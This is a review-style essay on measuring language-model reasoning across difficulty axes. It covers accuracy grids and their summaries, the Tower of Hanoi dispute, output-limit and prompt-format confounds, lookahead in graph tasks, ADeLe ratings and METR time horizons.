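At n = 1,024, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original problems but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Its mean accuracy over the two versions was 73.1%. Two independent answers with that accuracy would both be right about 53% of the time, so getting one version right was only weak evidence that the model would get the other right. Across all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the alternative, but it got exactly one version right in a third of the pairs. The two scores were close because nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

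More reasoning extended the range over which a model succeeded. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered more than 99% of problems correctly in both versions up to n = 1,024. In a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the alternative. Jiang and Zhai presented the problems in that set differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

A large n doesn't require deep reasoning here. The question concerns the two ends of the line, so one statement about Amy is enough to answer it. If she is in front of anyone, she must be at the front. The failures show that models don't apply the ordering rule reliably, but not how long a chain of inferences they can follow.

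One wrong answer proves that a model doesn't meet the condition, but no finite test can prove that it does. Getting 200 pairs out of 200 right shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate at that size is below about 1.5%. The result also depends on how many questions the test has. A model that solves 99.9% of pairs would have just a 17% chance of solving all 1,800 pairs from n = 4 to 1,024, though it might be usable. For most purposes, a minimum accuracy, such as 99%, in every cell and for every wording is a more practical requirement.

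### Compressing a surface

Comparing dozens of models usually requires a shorter summary of each than a full grid. Here are four simple summaries for models A and B.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Cells with at least 50% accuracy | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 50% accuracy contour | Between 30 and 100 rooms, at every depth | Between 10 and 20 moves, at every size |
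| Change per column / per row, in points | −40 / 0 | 0 / −40 |

Counting the cells above a threshold measures the size of the region where a model is accurate enough. The count is easy to understand, but like the average, it can't distinguish A from B. It also depends on which values the designer chose for the axes.

The area under an accuracy curve also depends on a choice of weights, because the scale of the axis sets how much each gap between points counts. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) uses this area to summarise how well models that read images cope with changes in resolution, a single axis. The calculation averages the accuracies at each pair of neighbouring points, then averages those results. In the earlier invented example, with 99% accuracy per step and tests at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, the area is 77% if all gaps count equally and 67% if each gap counts in proportion to the steps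 it covers.

*Can't Find Waldo* evaluates each model only on the questions it got right at the original resolution, to separate robustness from general ability. Each model's area then covers a different set of questions, so a weak model that gets only easy ones right could look robust.

A contour shows where a model fails. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (2024) and its successor *RBF++* (2025) define the "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which accuracy stays above a threshold. The earlier paper finds the 90% boundary by binary search, which tests a middle difficulty, discards half the range, and repeats. Searching 128 levels this way takes only about seven tests, but it can return the wrong boundary if accuracy dips and recovers. A contour doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls beyond it, which matters if some problems will be slightly harder than expected.

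Slopes describe how sensitive a model is to each axis. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* fits one straight line to accuracy as the number of digits grows and another as the number of operations grows. A model that fails everywhere and one that succeeds everywhere both have a slope of zero. The paper therefore leaves out the largest operation counts, where several curves flatten near zero, and interprets the slopes alongside the full curves. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) instead uses a single decay rate for the whole curve. This is the geometric model p^N again, and it fails in the same cases.

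Row and column averages are another option. For model A, adding a cell's row average to its column average and subtracting the overall average gives the exact accuracy in every cell. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) uses the difference between this prediction and the real accuracy to find combinations of language and subject that are unexpectedly hard in audio tests. Language and subject are not structural dimensions, but the calculation works for any two-way table. Averages alone are a poor substitute for the earlier grid of 15 cells, in which accuracy was p(s)^N, because the calculation predicts 106% for 5 steps and 10 states, where the real figure is 95%.

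### Summaries that estimate abilities

Item response models can replace a surface with a few estimated abilities. The linear logistic test model, which *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces to Fischer in 1973, calculates a problem's difficulty from its properties. For the room puzzle, it would be

difficulty = w₁ × moves + w₂ × rooms

with the same two weights for every model. This solves the problem of predicting the difficulty of a new puzzle before anyone has tried it. But as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, each test-taker still has only one ability, so A and B remain a problem for it, as they were for the Rasch model.

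Multidimensional item response models describe each test-taker by several abilities. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, estimated 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 language models. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it needs, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers then fitted the abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using a small neural network in which a higher ability never reduces the chance of a correct answer.

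The fitted abilities predicted results on questions that weren't used in the fitting. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher probability of success to the first 80–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. A grid's questions come from a generator, so they don't need to be labelled and there are enough of them.

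The shortest summary of a model's accuracy is a single threshold on a single task. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas, and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates strings it usually counts exactly right from strings it usually gets wrong. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

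One number describes these curves well because they are steep. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a tenth of the cut-off, whereas geometric decay would spread the same drop over twice the cut-off. Repeated measurements could still differ by 20–30%, so small differences between models mean little.

The cut-off also depends on the symbols. One model counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the string, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the cut-off. Among six models with similar capacities, they accounted for 39%. Like an average, the probe therefore separates models well when their capacities are far apart and much less well when they are close.

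A threshold on one task may not apply to another, either. Dai and Fan also measured how many swaps models could follow when tracking four objects. For 13 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on raised the tracking limit by a median factor of 4.6 but the counting limit by a factor of only 1.07.

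## Can an axis measure something other than the difficulty it is named for?

Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on top of a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the shortest solution and triples the number of possible arrangements. If the model has to list every move, the length of its answer also roughly doubles. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

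| Disks | Moves | Possible arrangements | Tokens to list the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 243 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 6,561 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 59,049 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 531,441 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 14,348,907 | 327,670 |

If accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls as the number of disks grows, the cause could be the number of moves, the size of the state space or the amount of text the model has to write. Varying only the number of disks can't separate these causes. This problem became the subject of a public dispute in June 2025.

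### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two groups of pieces on a line have to swap places. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers varied only the size of each puzzle, so the study is a set of one-parameter sweeps rather than a grid. They analysed 25 samples per model at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per response.

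Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, and on River Crossing most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The models at first wrote more reasoning for larger puzzles, then wrote less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the solution didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger puzzles.

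Sceptics of language models welcomed the result. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that models that fail at such a well-known puzzle are very unlikely to lead to general intelligence. It also acknowledged that many people make mistakes with 8 disks.

### Objections and replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Some of its objections were nevertheless correct.

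The strongest objection concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested puzzles of these sizes and counted every answer as a failure. They removed these sizes in a revised version and pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs.

Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into the output limit. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. This could explain failures on the largest puzzles, which Apple also removed, but not a collapse at 8 disks. Lawsen accepts this in a revised reply and suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and Apple's simulator found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8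 disks.

Another possibility is that small errors add up. Suppose a model solves half of all 7-disk puzzles and is equally likely to get each move right. It would then solve 25% of 8-disk puzzles, 6% of 9-disk puzzles and 0.4% of 10-disk puzzles. Each disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy plotted against the number of disks seems to collapse even if the error rate per move is constant. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same error rate would give 84% at 5 disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

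Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. It still collapsed at 8 disks, whereas with normal sampling it scored 18.2% at 8 disks and collapsed at 9. But temperature zero removes only the randomness in choosing tokens. The most probable move can still be wrong, and the chance of reaching a position where it is wrong grows with the number of moves.

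Raju and Netrapalli separated some of these factors by always using 10 disks and asking for only the first c moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted their formula for accumulating errors. The number of possible arrangements stayed the same, so it can't have caused the drop. The number of moves and the length of the answer still grew together.

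### The replication with Gemini

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so the length of a single response wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers attribute the failures to the puzzle's structural complexity, but solving it with 8 disks still takes 255 correct moves, so accumulating errors could also explain them.

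When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at only 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

On River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues varied both the number of actor-agent pairs and the size of the boat, leaving out combinations with no solution. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever away from their agent. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the model only has to repeat one pattern.

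Gemini also had little trouble solving the three-pair puzzle with a two-person boat, which most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve, so that failure was a limitation of those particular models.

### Which claims survived?

The models Apple tested failed on Tower of Hanoi at sizes where the answer fitted easily within the output limit. The results for River Crossing with six or more pairs were invalid. The larger claim that reasoning models have a fundamental limit doesn't follow from these sweeps, because a small error rate per move could produce much of the collapse.

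*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* makes a fixed limit on puzzle size even less plausible. It used a system in which each model call produces one move, and the system solved the 20-disk puzzle in more than a million moves without a mistake. This result is for the whole system and doesn't show that a model can write the same solution in one response.

The finding about supplied algorithms is weaker than it looks. Shojaee and colleagues say the model only has to execute prescribed steps. This is true of their Tower of Hanoi algorithm, but their Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026) provides a better test by putting the optimal strategy for both puzzles in the prompt. It also has the model give the new position after every move, which helps distinguish choosing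 the wrong move from carrying out the right one incorrectly.

Evidence on the drop in reasoning length is mixed. Petty and colleagues found a similar drop when models judged long strings against a grammar. But when Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 grid puzzles, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest, while its average response grew from about 4,200 tokens to 19,900. Kimi K2 averaged 61,300 tokens per puzzle at the hardest level and solved 1%. These are averages over all the puzzles, so responses could still have become shorter on some of them.

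The models Apple tested date from early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on the strongest models of late 2026. How far these newer models would get on Tower of Hanoi before failing is therefore unknown. Grok 4.6's success on PetriBench's longest MinimumTokenSteps problems suggests that they would get further than the models Apple tested.

### Prompt length and text format

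Larger problems usually need longer prompts, so a model may fail because it has more text to read. Koussios and colleagues wrote the same Petri nets in three formats, which provides a check on this. The edge list is a compact list of connections, JSON is a general data format with named fields, and PNML is a much wordier standard format for Petri nets. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on a quarter of the benchmark and the average prompt length in tokens.

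| Format | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 60.7% (2,352) | 40.1% (4,853) | 29.9% (8,112) |
| JSON | 65.1% (3,362) | 45.5% (7,115) | 36.0% (11,963) |
| PNML | 66.9% (8,578) | 46.5% (18,663) | 36.5% (31,484) |

Changing the format moved accuracy by up to 6.6 points but preserved the order of the tiers and the drop of about 30 points from easy to hard. Easy nets in PNML take slightly more tokens than hard nets in the edge list, yet accuracy was 66.9% on the easy nets and 29.9% on the hard ones, so prompt length alone can't explain the gap. The longest format also had the highest accuracy in every tier.

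The stable average hides some differences. MinimumTokenSteps was much more sensitive to format than the other tasks, and the order of the tiers was less consistent for models close to guessing. The extra text in PNML is mostly markup, which gives the model nothing more to keep track of. But in Zhao's experiment, longer lists of numbers lowered accuracy even though the model had to carry out the same 24 steps. A thorough control for prompt length would therefore use two kinds of padding, one with wordier sentences and the other with extra rules or numbers that the solution never uses.

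### The length and format of the answer

A tester can check whether a model fails because it has to write too much by giving it the correct list of 1,023 moves for the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi and asking for a copy. Grid-Bench's problems with no events test the same thing for grids. The tester can also vary the number of disks without changing the length of the answer by starting from random positions partway through the solution and always asking for the next 50 moves.

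Asking for only one late move also shortens the answer, but it may change the problem. In the standard solution, the disk that moves at step k depends only on how many times k can be divided evenly by 2. For 96 that is five times, so step 96 moves the sixth-smallest disk. A model that knows this rule can identify the disk without working out the first 95 moves.

The required format can matter as much as the length. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) compared three prompts on hard competition mathematics. One was a short request to think step by step. Another asked for a detailed JSON answer with fields for the approach, steps and checks. The control was a long prose prompt that asked for the same details without JSON. The table gives accuracy in percent.

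| Model | Short prompt | Long prose prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's accuracy fell 8 points with the longer instructions and another 28 with the JSON format. Much of this loss occurred because Haiku ran out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled its token limit and no answers were cut off, so little of its loss came from running out of tokens. Haiku's accuracy returned to 82% when it could reason freely before filling in the JSON.

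On easy school problems, Haiku scored 96% with or without JSON. The same format can therefore leave accuracy unchanged in the easy corner of a grid but lower it a lot in the hard corner, making accuracy fall more steeply across the grid than it would with free-form answers. Repeating a few cells from both corners, with the model reasoning first and formatting its answer afterwards, would reveal this effect.

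### The output budget

A shared output limit could also explain why models of very different sizes failed at the same number of products in the algebra study by Patil and colleagues. Running the same problems again with a larger limit would test this directly.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested models on mathematics and science questions with the models' separate thinking mode turned off. In mathematics, 49 of 450 responses from three Qwen models and 5 of 300 from two DeepSeek models reached the 2,048-token limit without a final answer. No science responses did. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all five missing answers appeared, three right and two wrong.

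The effect of one limit thus depends on both the model and the task. Scoring caused a larger problem in the same study. An automatic scorer put the DeepSeek models 7.9 points behind Qwen in mathematics. After three language models rechecked some of the answers it had marked wrong, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The recheck covered 70 DeepSeek answers at that limit but only 24 from Qwen, so it doesn't settle which models are better. Testers should therefore check rejected answers equally thoroughly for every model and cell.

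A limit can also create a sudden drop at the end of an axis. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, which generates puzzles about the order of events. A prompt might state that A overlaps B and that B comes before C, then ask whether A comes before C. TRACE combines the number of events and the types of relation into one difficulty score, so the test is a sweep. Across the six levels tested, the average number of events per puzzle rose from 3 to 16.

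Zhou and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning exceeded this limit on 74 of 200 problems at the hardest level, but on no more than 18 at any other level. They describe this as exhausting the context window, but the context window is the total amount of text a model can handle, not the limit they set on each response.

The published percentages imply that R1 gave the right final answer to 125 of the 126 problems it finished. Its apparent decline at the hardest level therefore came almost entirely from unfinished responses. The unfinished problems were probably harder than the others, so a larger limit might not have brought R1 to 99%, but the published results don't show where its reasoning would have failed.

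### Number size and tokenisation

In arithmetic, a longer chain often produces larger numbers. Ten multiplications by 7, starting from 1, end at 282,475,249, so a model may fail because of the nine-digit number rather than the ten steps. One control is to divide by 97 after every step and keep only the remainder, so that every result stays below 97 however long the chain is. The division has to be part of every step in every cell. To test number size separately, the tester can keep the chain at ten steps and replace 97 with a larger prime, such as 9,973.

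Tokenisation, the way a model's text is split into tokens, can also change along an axis. If a machine's states have names like "state7" and "state1234", the names in larger machines may take more tokens. The tester can choose names that are one token long in every model under test, then rerun the same machines with names that split into two. A similar check for numbers is to write the same digits with and without spaces. The large effect of separators in Dai and Fan's counting test may have come from tokenisation, but changing the separator changed the symbol as well as the tokens.

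### Shortcuts

A model can also get answers right without doing the work an axis is supposed to measure. Koussios and colleagues checked for this by training a simple statistical model on features such as the number of places, transitions and tokens in each net. It beat a trivial guessing rule by at most 4 points on any task, and did worse than the rule on two tasks. Those counts therefore help very little in predicting the answers, although a more complicated clue could still exist.

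TRACE's questions may be easier to guess. For each pair of events, exactly one of 13 possible relations is true, and the generator makes a yes-or-no question from each relation. If the test drew evenly from these questions, always answering "no" would be right 92% of the time. Balancing yes and no answers within each cell would remove this shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues used a different control, checking the models' written steps. A 14-billion-parameter model gave the right answer after at least one invalid step on 28% of problems, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 8%. They call these cases spurious guessing, but some may be sound reasoning. For example, a model might correctly conclude from two facts that A is before C, meets C or overlaps C. If the remaining facts leave only "before", the checker marks that step invalid because the model hasn't yet narrowed it down.

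### Effort and tools are axes too

The table shows how the reasoning effort setting affects two models' accuracy in PetriBench, in percent.

| Model and effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7 | 52.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 92.9 | 81.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 84.3 | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 90.4 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
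| Claude Opus 5, highest | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol loses 51 points from easy to hard problems at medium effort, and 19 at the highest effort. On hard problems, Claude Opus 5 is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort but behind it at the highest. Effort is therefore another dimension of the grid, and which model looks better can depend on the setting used. Giving both models the same effort label doesn't make the comparison equal, because "high" can mean very different numbers of tokens for different models.

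More effort doesn't always improve accuracy. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on hard ReachableMarkings problems fell from 82.0% at high effort to 72.2% at the highest effort. With 400 problems, that drop is too large to attribute to chance.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.7% on a sample of PetriBench, about the same as guessing, and most of the difference between easy and hard problems disappeared. It often wrote long explanations in its visible answer without becoming more accurate. Someone who tested the model only this way might conclude that the axes had nothing to do with difficulty.

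Giving a model a code interpreter, which lets it write and run programs, can change what an axis measures. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Listing the moves would take over 300,000 tokens. The same short program works for any number of disks, so adding disks hardly makes writing it harder.

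*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of tools on problems with long chains of steps. At large depths, frontier models without tools were right about 1% of the time. With tools, accuracy was 88% (44 of 50), even counting failed requests as wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model can carry out steps itself. But a grid made without an interpreter describes the wrong system for someone who will use the model with one. The grid's caption should give the effort level, output limit, tools, prompt and answer format in either case.

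### A small test for an axis

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is less accurate on larger finite-state machines because they have more states or because their prompts are longer. Each machine has two actions, so 5 states need 10 rules and 20 states need 40. The tester writes every machine in two ways, using about 4 tokens per rule in one version ("cat red desk") and 16 in the other, and always asks where the same number of actions leads. The rules then take up this many tokens:

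| | 5 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Short wording | 40 | 160 |
| Long wording | 160 | 640 |

Within each column, the machine stays the same while the rules become four times as long. If accuracy hardly changes within a column, length isn't the main problem. The two cells with 160 tokens differ in the number of states, so if their accuracy differs after a correction for guessing, prompt length can't be the reason.

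The two 160-token cells also differ in wording, so the tester should compare the difference in accuracy between them with the effect of wording within each column. With 400 machines of each size and both wordings for every machine, the test requires 1,600 answers. Near 50% accuracy, it measures the difference between the two cells to within about 7 points, or somewhat less precisely after the correction for guessing.

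If the number of states and prompt length both affect accuracy, the tester can adjust the wording so that every prompt in the full grid has the same length, or make length a third axis.

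## Do results on generated puzzles predict performance on real tasks?

A grid of generated puzzles can predict a model's accuracy on real work only if the work has a place on the grid. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model will correctly trace deliveries through its warehouses. Someone has to work out how many steps and locations each delivery involves, then count how often each combination occurs. If v(x,y) is the share of the company's tasks that fall in a cell, and p(x,y) is the model's accuracy on generated problems in that cell, then

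predicted accuracy = Σ v(x,y) · p(x,y)

This is the formula for a benchmark score, with the company's mix of tasks in place of the test designer's. The prediction also assumes that the model is as accurate on the real tasks in a cell as on the generated ones. That is true if accuracy depends only on x and y, or if everything else that affects it is much the same in both kinds of task.

Predicting which models are generally strong is easier. For example, PetriBench ranks models in nearly the same order as a general index does, although few people work with Petri nets. But the company can't work out from a ranking alone how many deliveries the model will get wrong.

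### Lookahead and branching

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to connect a grid to real data. They generated graphs, which are networks of numbered points joined by one-way links, and asked models for a path from a start point to a goal. One parameter of the grid was the number of branches (B), meaning the links that leave the start point. The other was the lookahead (L), the number of steps ahead a search must go before it is clear which branch to take.

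Suppose the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. Point 5 has two branches, to 4 and to 3, so B is 2. After one step, either branch could still be right, but a second step shows that 4 leads only to 1 and that 3 leads to the goal, so L is also 2. In a simple chain, L is 1 whatever its length, because there is only one way to go.

Rameshkumar and colleagues generated ten problems for each combination of 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches with lookaheads from 2 to 800. They tested two models without dedicated reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to about zero as lookahead increased. The drop came at a larger lookahead for the reasoning models, around 100 to 200, and at a smaller one when there were more branches. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3 on a few combinations.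 At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

With ten problems in a cell, a model that scores zero could still have a true accuracy as high as 28%, so the overall drop is much better established than the result in any one cell.

R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limits, so those limits don't explain the reasoning models' failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 responses in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, and in 15 of them R1 had overlooked a link stated in the prompt. They also tested chains with up to 1,536 steps. Accuracy fell on long chains when the links were in random order, but all the models were almost perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of travel. Much of the difficulty therefore came from finding the next link in a shuffled list, which a model with a searchable database wouldn't have to do.

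The same models scored far higher on an older benchmark, NLGraph. On its hard tier, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96%. But the average lookahead in that tier is at most about 1.8, so those scores cover only the low-lookahead part of the grid.

### Where do real graphs and proofs fall?

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of points in existing graphs, including ConceptNet (a collection of common-sense facts), part of Wikidata, and a network of academic citations. In the Wikidata graph, and in a pool of 24 other graph datasets, about 99% of pairs had a lookahead below 100, and so below the level at which the reasoning models began to fail.

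The comparison for proofs used NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, and treated the number of lines in a proof as equivalent to lookahead. Accuracy on generated proof problems collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. The median proof in NaturalProofs has 16 lines, and the 75th percentile is 32 lines.

They conclude that most real examples fall in the region where reasoning models succeed, with a long tail of harder ones beyond it. The evidence supports this well for the two graph collections, at least for lookahead. For proofs, whether "most" is accurate depends on where the region ends. About half of the real proofs lie outside it if it ends at 16 lines, and a quarter do if it ends at 32.

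Even a 1% tail can matter when a job involves many queries. If each of 50 independent queries has a 1% chance of falling in the tail, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

The percentiles are also weak estimates of v(x,y), the share of real tasks in each cell, because Rameshkumar and colleagues counted pairs of points rather than requests people made. Most pairs in a large knowledge graph would make questions that nobody asks. Path length can also overstate the work needed to answer a question. One of their deep questions asks how many asteroids were found between one of Jupiter's Trojan asteroids and asteroid 4239 Goodman, which they say takes 177 steps in a version of Wikidata. The path probably runs through the asteroids in catalogue order. If so, a model could get the answer by subtracting one catalogue number from the other.

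A more direct test used a sample of real proofs from NaturalProofs, with one line changed in each, and models had to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer, much as it had on the generated problems. This is some evidence that the pattern carries over, but finding an error is a different task from choosing the next step, and a longer proof has more lines where the error could be. The models also reported errors in some unmodified proofs, partly because the dataset is noisy.

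### The same graph in two forms

The study's own results are evidence against the assumption that accuracy depends only on L and B. Rameshkumar and colleagues rewrote their graphs as lists of statements with invented words, such as "if someone is movo, then they are retil". The model had to name only the next step of the proof, which should have been easier than writing a whole path. But R1 and o3 began to fail at a lookahead between 10 and 64, well below the 100 to 200 at which accuracy had dropped on lists of links.

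The two versions of a graph belong in the same cell, as the original and renamed block-stacking puzzles did. The statements make the prompt longer, which may account for part of the difference.

At large lookaheads, accuracy on the statements levelled off at about 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the accuracy expected from guessing the next step at random.

Accuracy may also fall on real tasks as lookahead grows, but if rewording a graph can move the drop this far, there is little reason to expect the 50% contour to be in the same place.

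### ADeLe rates ordinary questions

Another approach is to rate what existing test questions demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in Nature in 2026, introduces a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains.

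Each scale has a written description and three example questions for every level. In one well-known psychology question, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones.

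The researchers ran 15 models on these questions. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the demand level and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeded 50% of the time. This is like a 50% horizon, but measured in rated levels instead of steps. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is below the demand.

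The researchers trained a statistical program for each model to predict which questions that model would answer correctly. Its inputs were each question's ratings on the 18 scales and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. These programs predicted success better than programs that used an embedding of the question (a list of numbers representing its text), and better than a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. Their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the method, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

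None of the grid studies has tested its predictions on such a wide range of unseen tasks. But 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeeded. If a model gets 75% of the questions right, a program that always predicts success will also be right 75% of the time. The comparison with the other two predictors is therefore more informative.

Some of ADeLe's predictive power may also have little to do with abilities. The researchers expected an important part of it to come from how unusual a question is, how much material it contains and how easily a model can guess the answer. They illustrate the amount of material with an exercise of ten simple additions, scored as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass it about 60% of the time, although each addition is no harder than it would be alone. They count this as an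 extraneous difficulty, but on a grid it could look like a limit on how many operations the model can handle.

The ratings are another source of error. A program can count the links in a graph exactly, but a language model that misunderstands a question may misjudge what it requires. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* includes a check with DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model as raters. Agreement would be reassuring, but the raters could make the same mistakes.

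The questions also come from benchmarks, so they have clear answers and don't require a conversation or weeks of background knowledge. ADeLe's success on unseen benchmark questions is therefore stronger evidence that results transfer between tests than that they transfer to real work.

### Human time as a single axis

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses tasks that are closer to paid work. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its axis is t, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. This isn't a structural dimension, since someone has to time people or estimate how long they would take. It is also a single axis, so the result is a curve and not a grid. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the analysis fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

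ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The model's 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

The time a task takes people is a useful guide to its difficulty for a model on average, but tasks of similar length can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical results. Something other than human time must account for much of the difference between these tasks. Two models with the same horizon could therefore fail on quite different tasks, like the two models in the room puzzle that had the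 same average.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models and compared this with how long it takes humans. Overall, tasks that take humans longer were harder for the models, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

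Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking whether the chosen measure predicts success and whether equal steps along it mean the same thing everywhere. They cite two studies, one of video-understanding tasks and one of a broad range of economic tasks, in which the time humans take predicted success poorly. An axis that works for software can therefore fail for other tasks, and a structural axis needs the same checks before anyone applies it to a new kind of task.

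### How far do METR's results reach?

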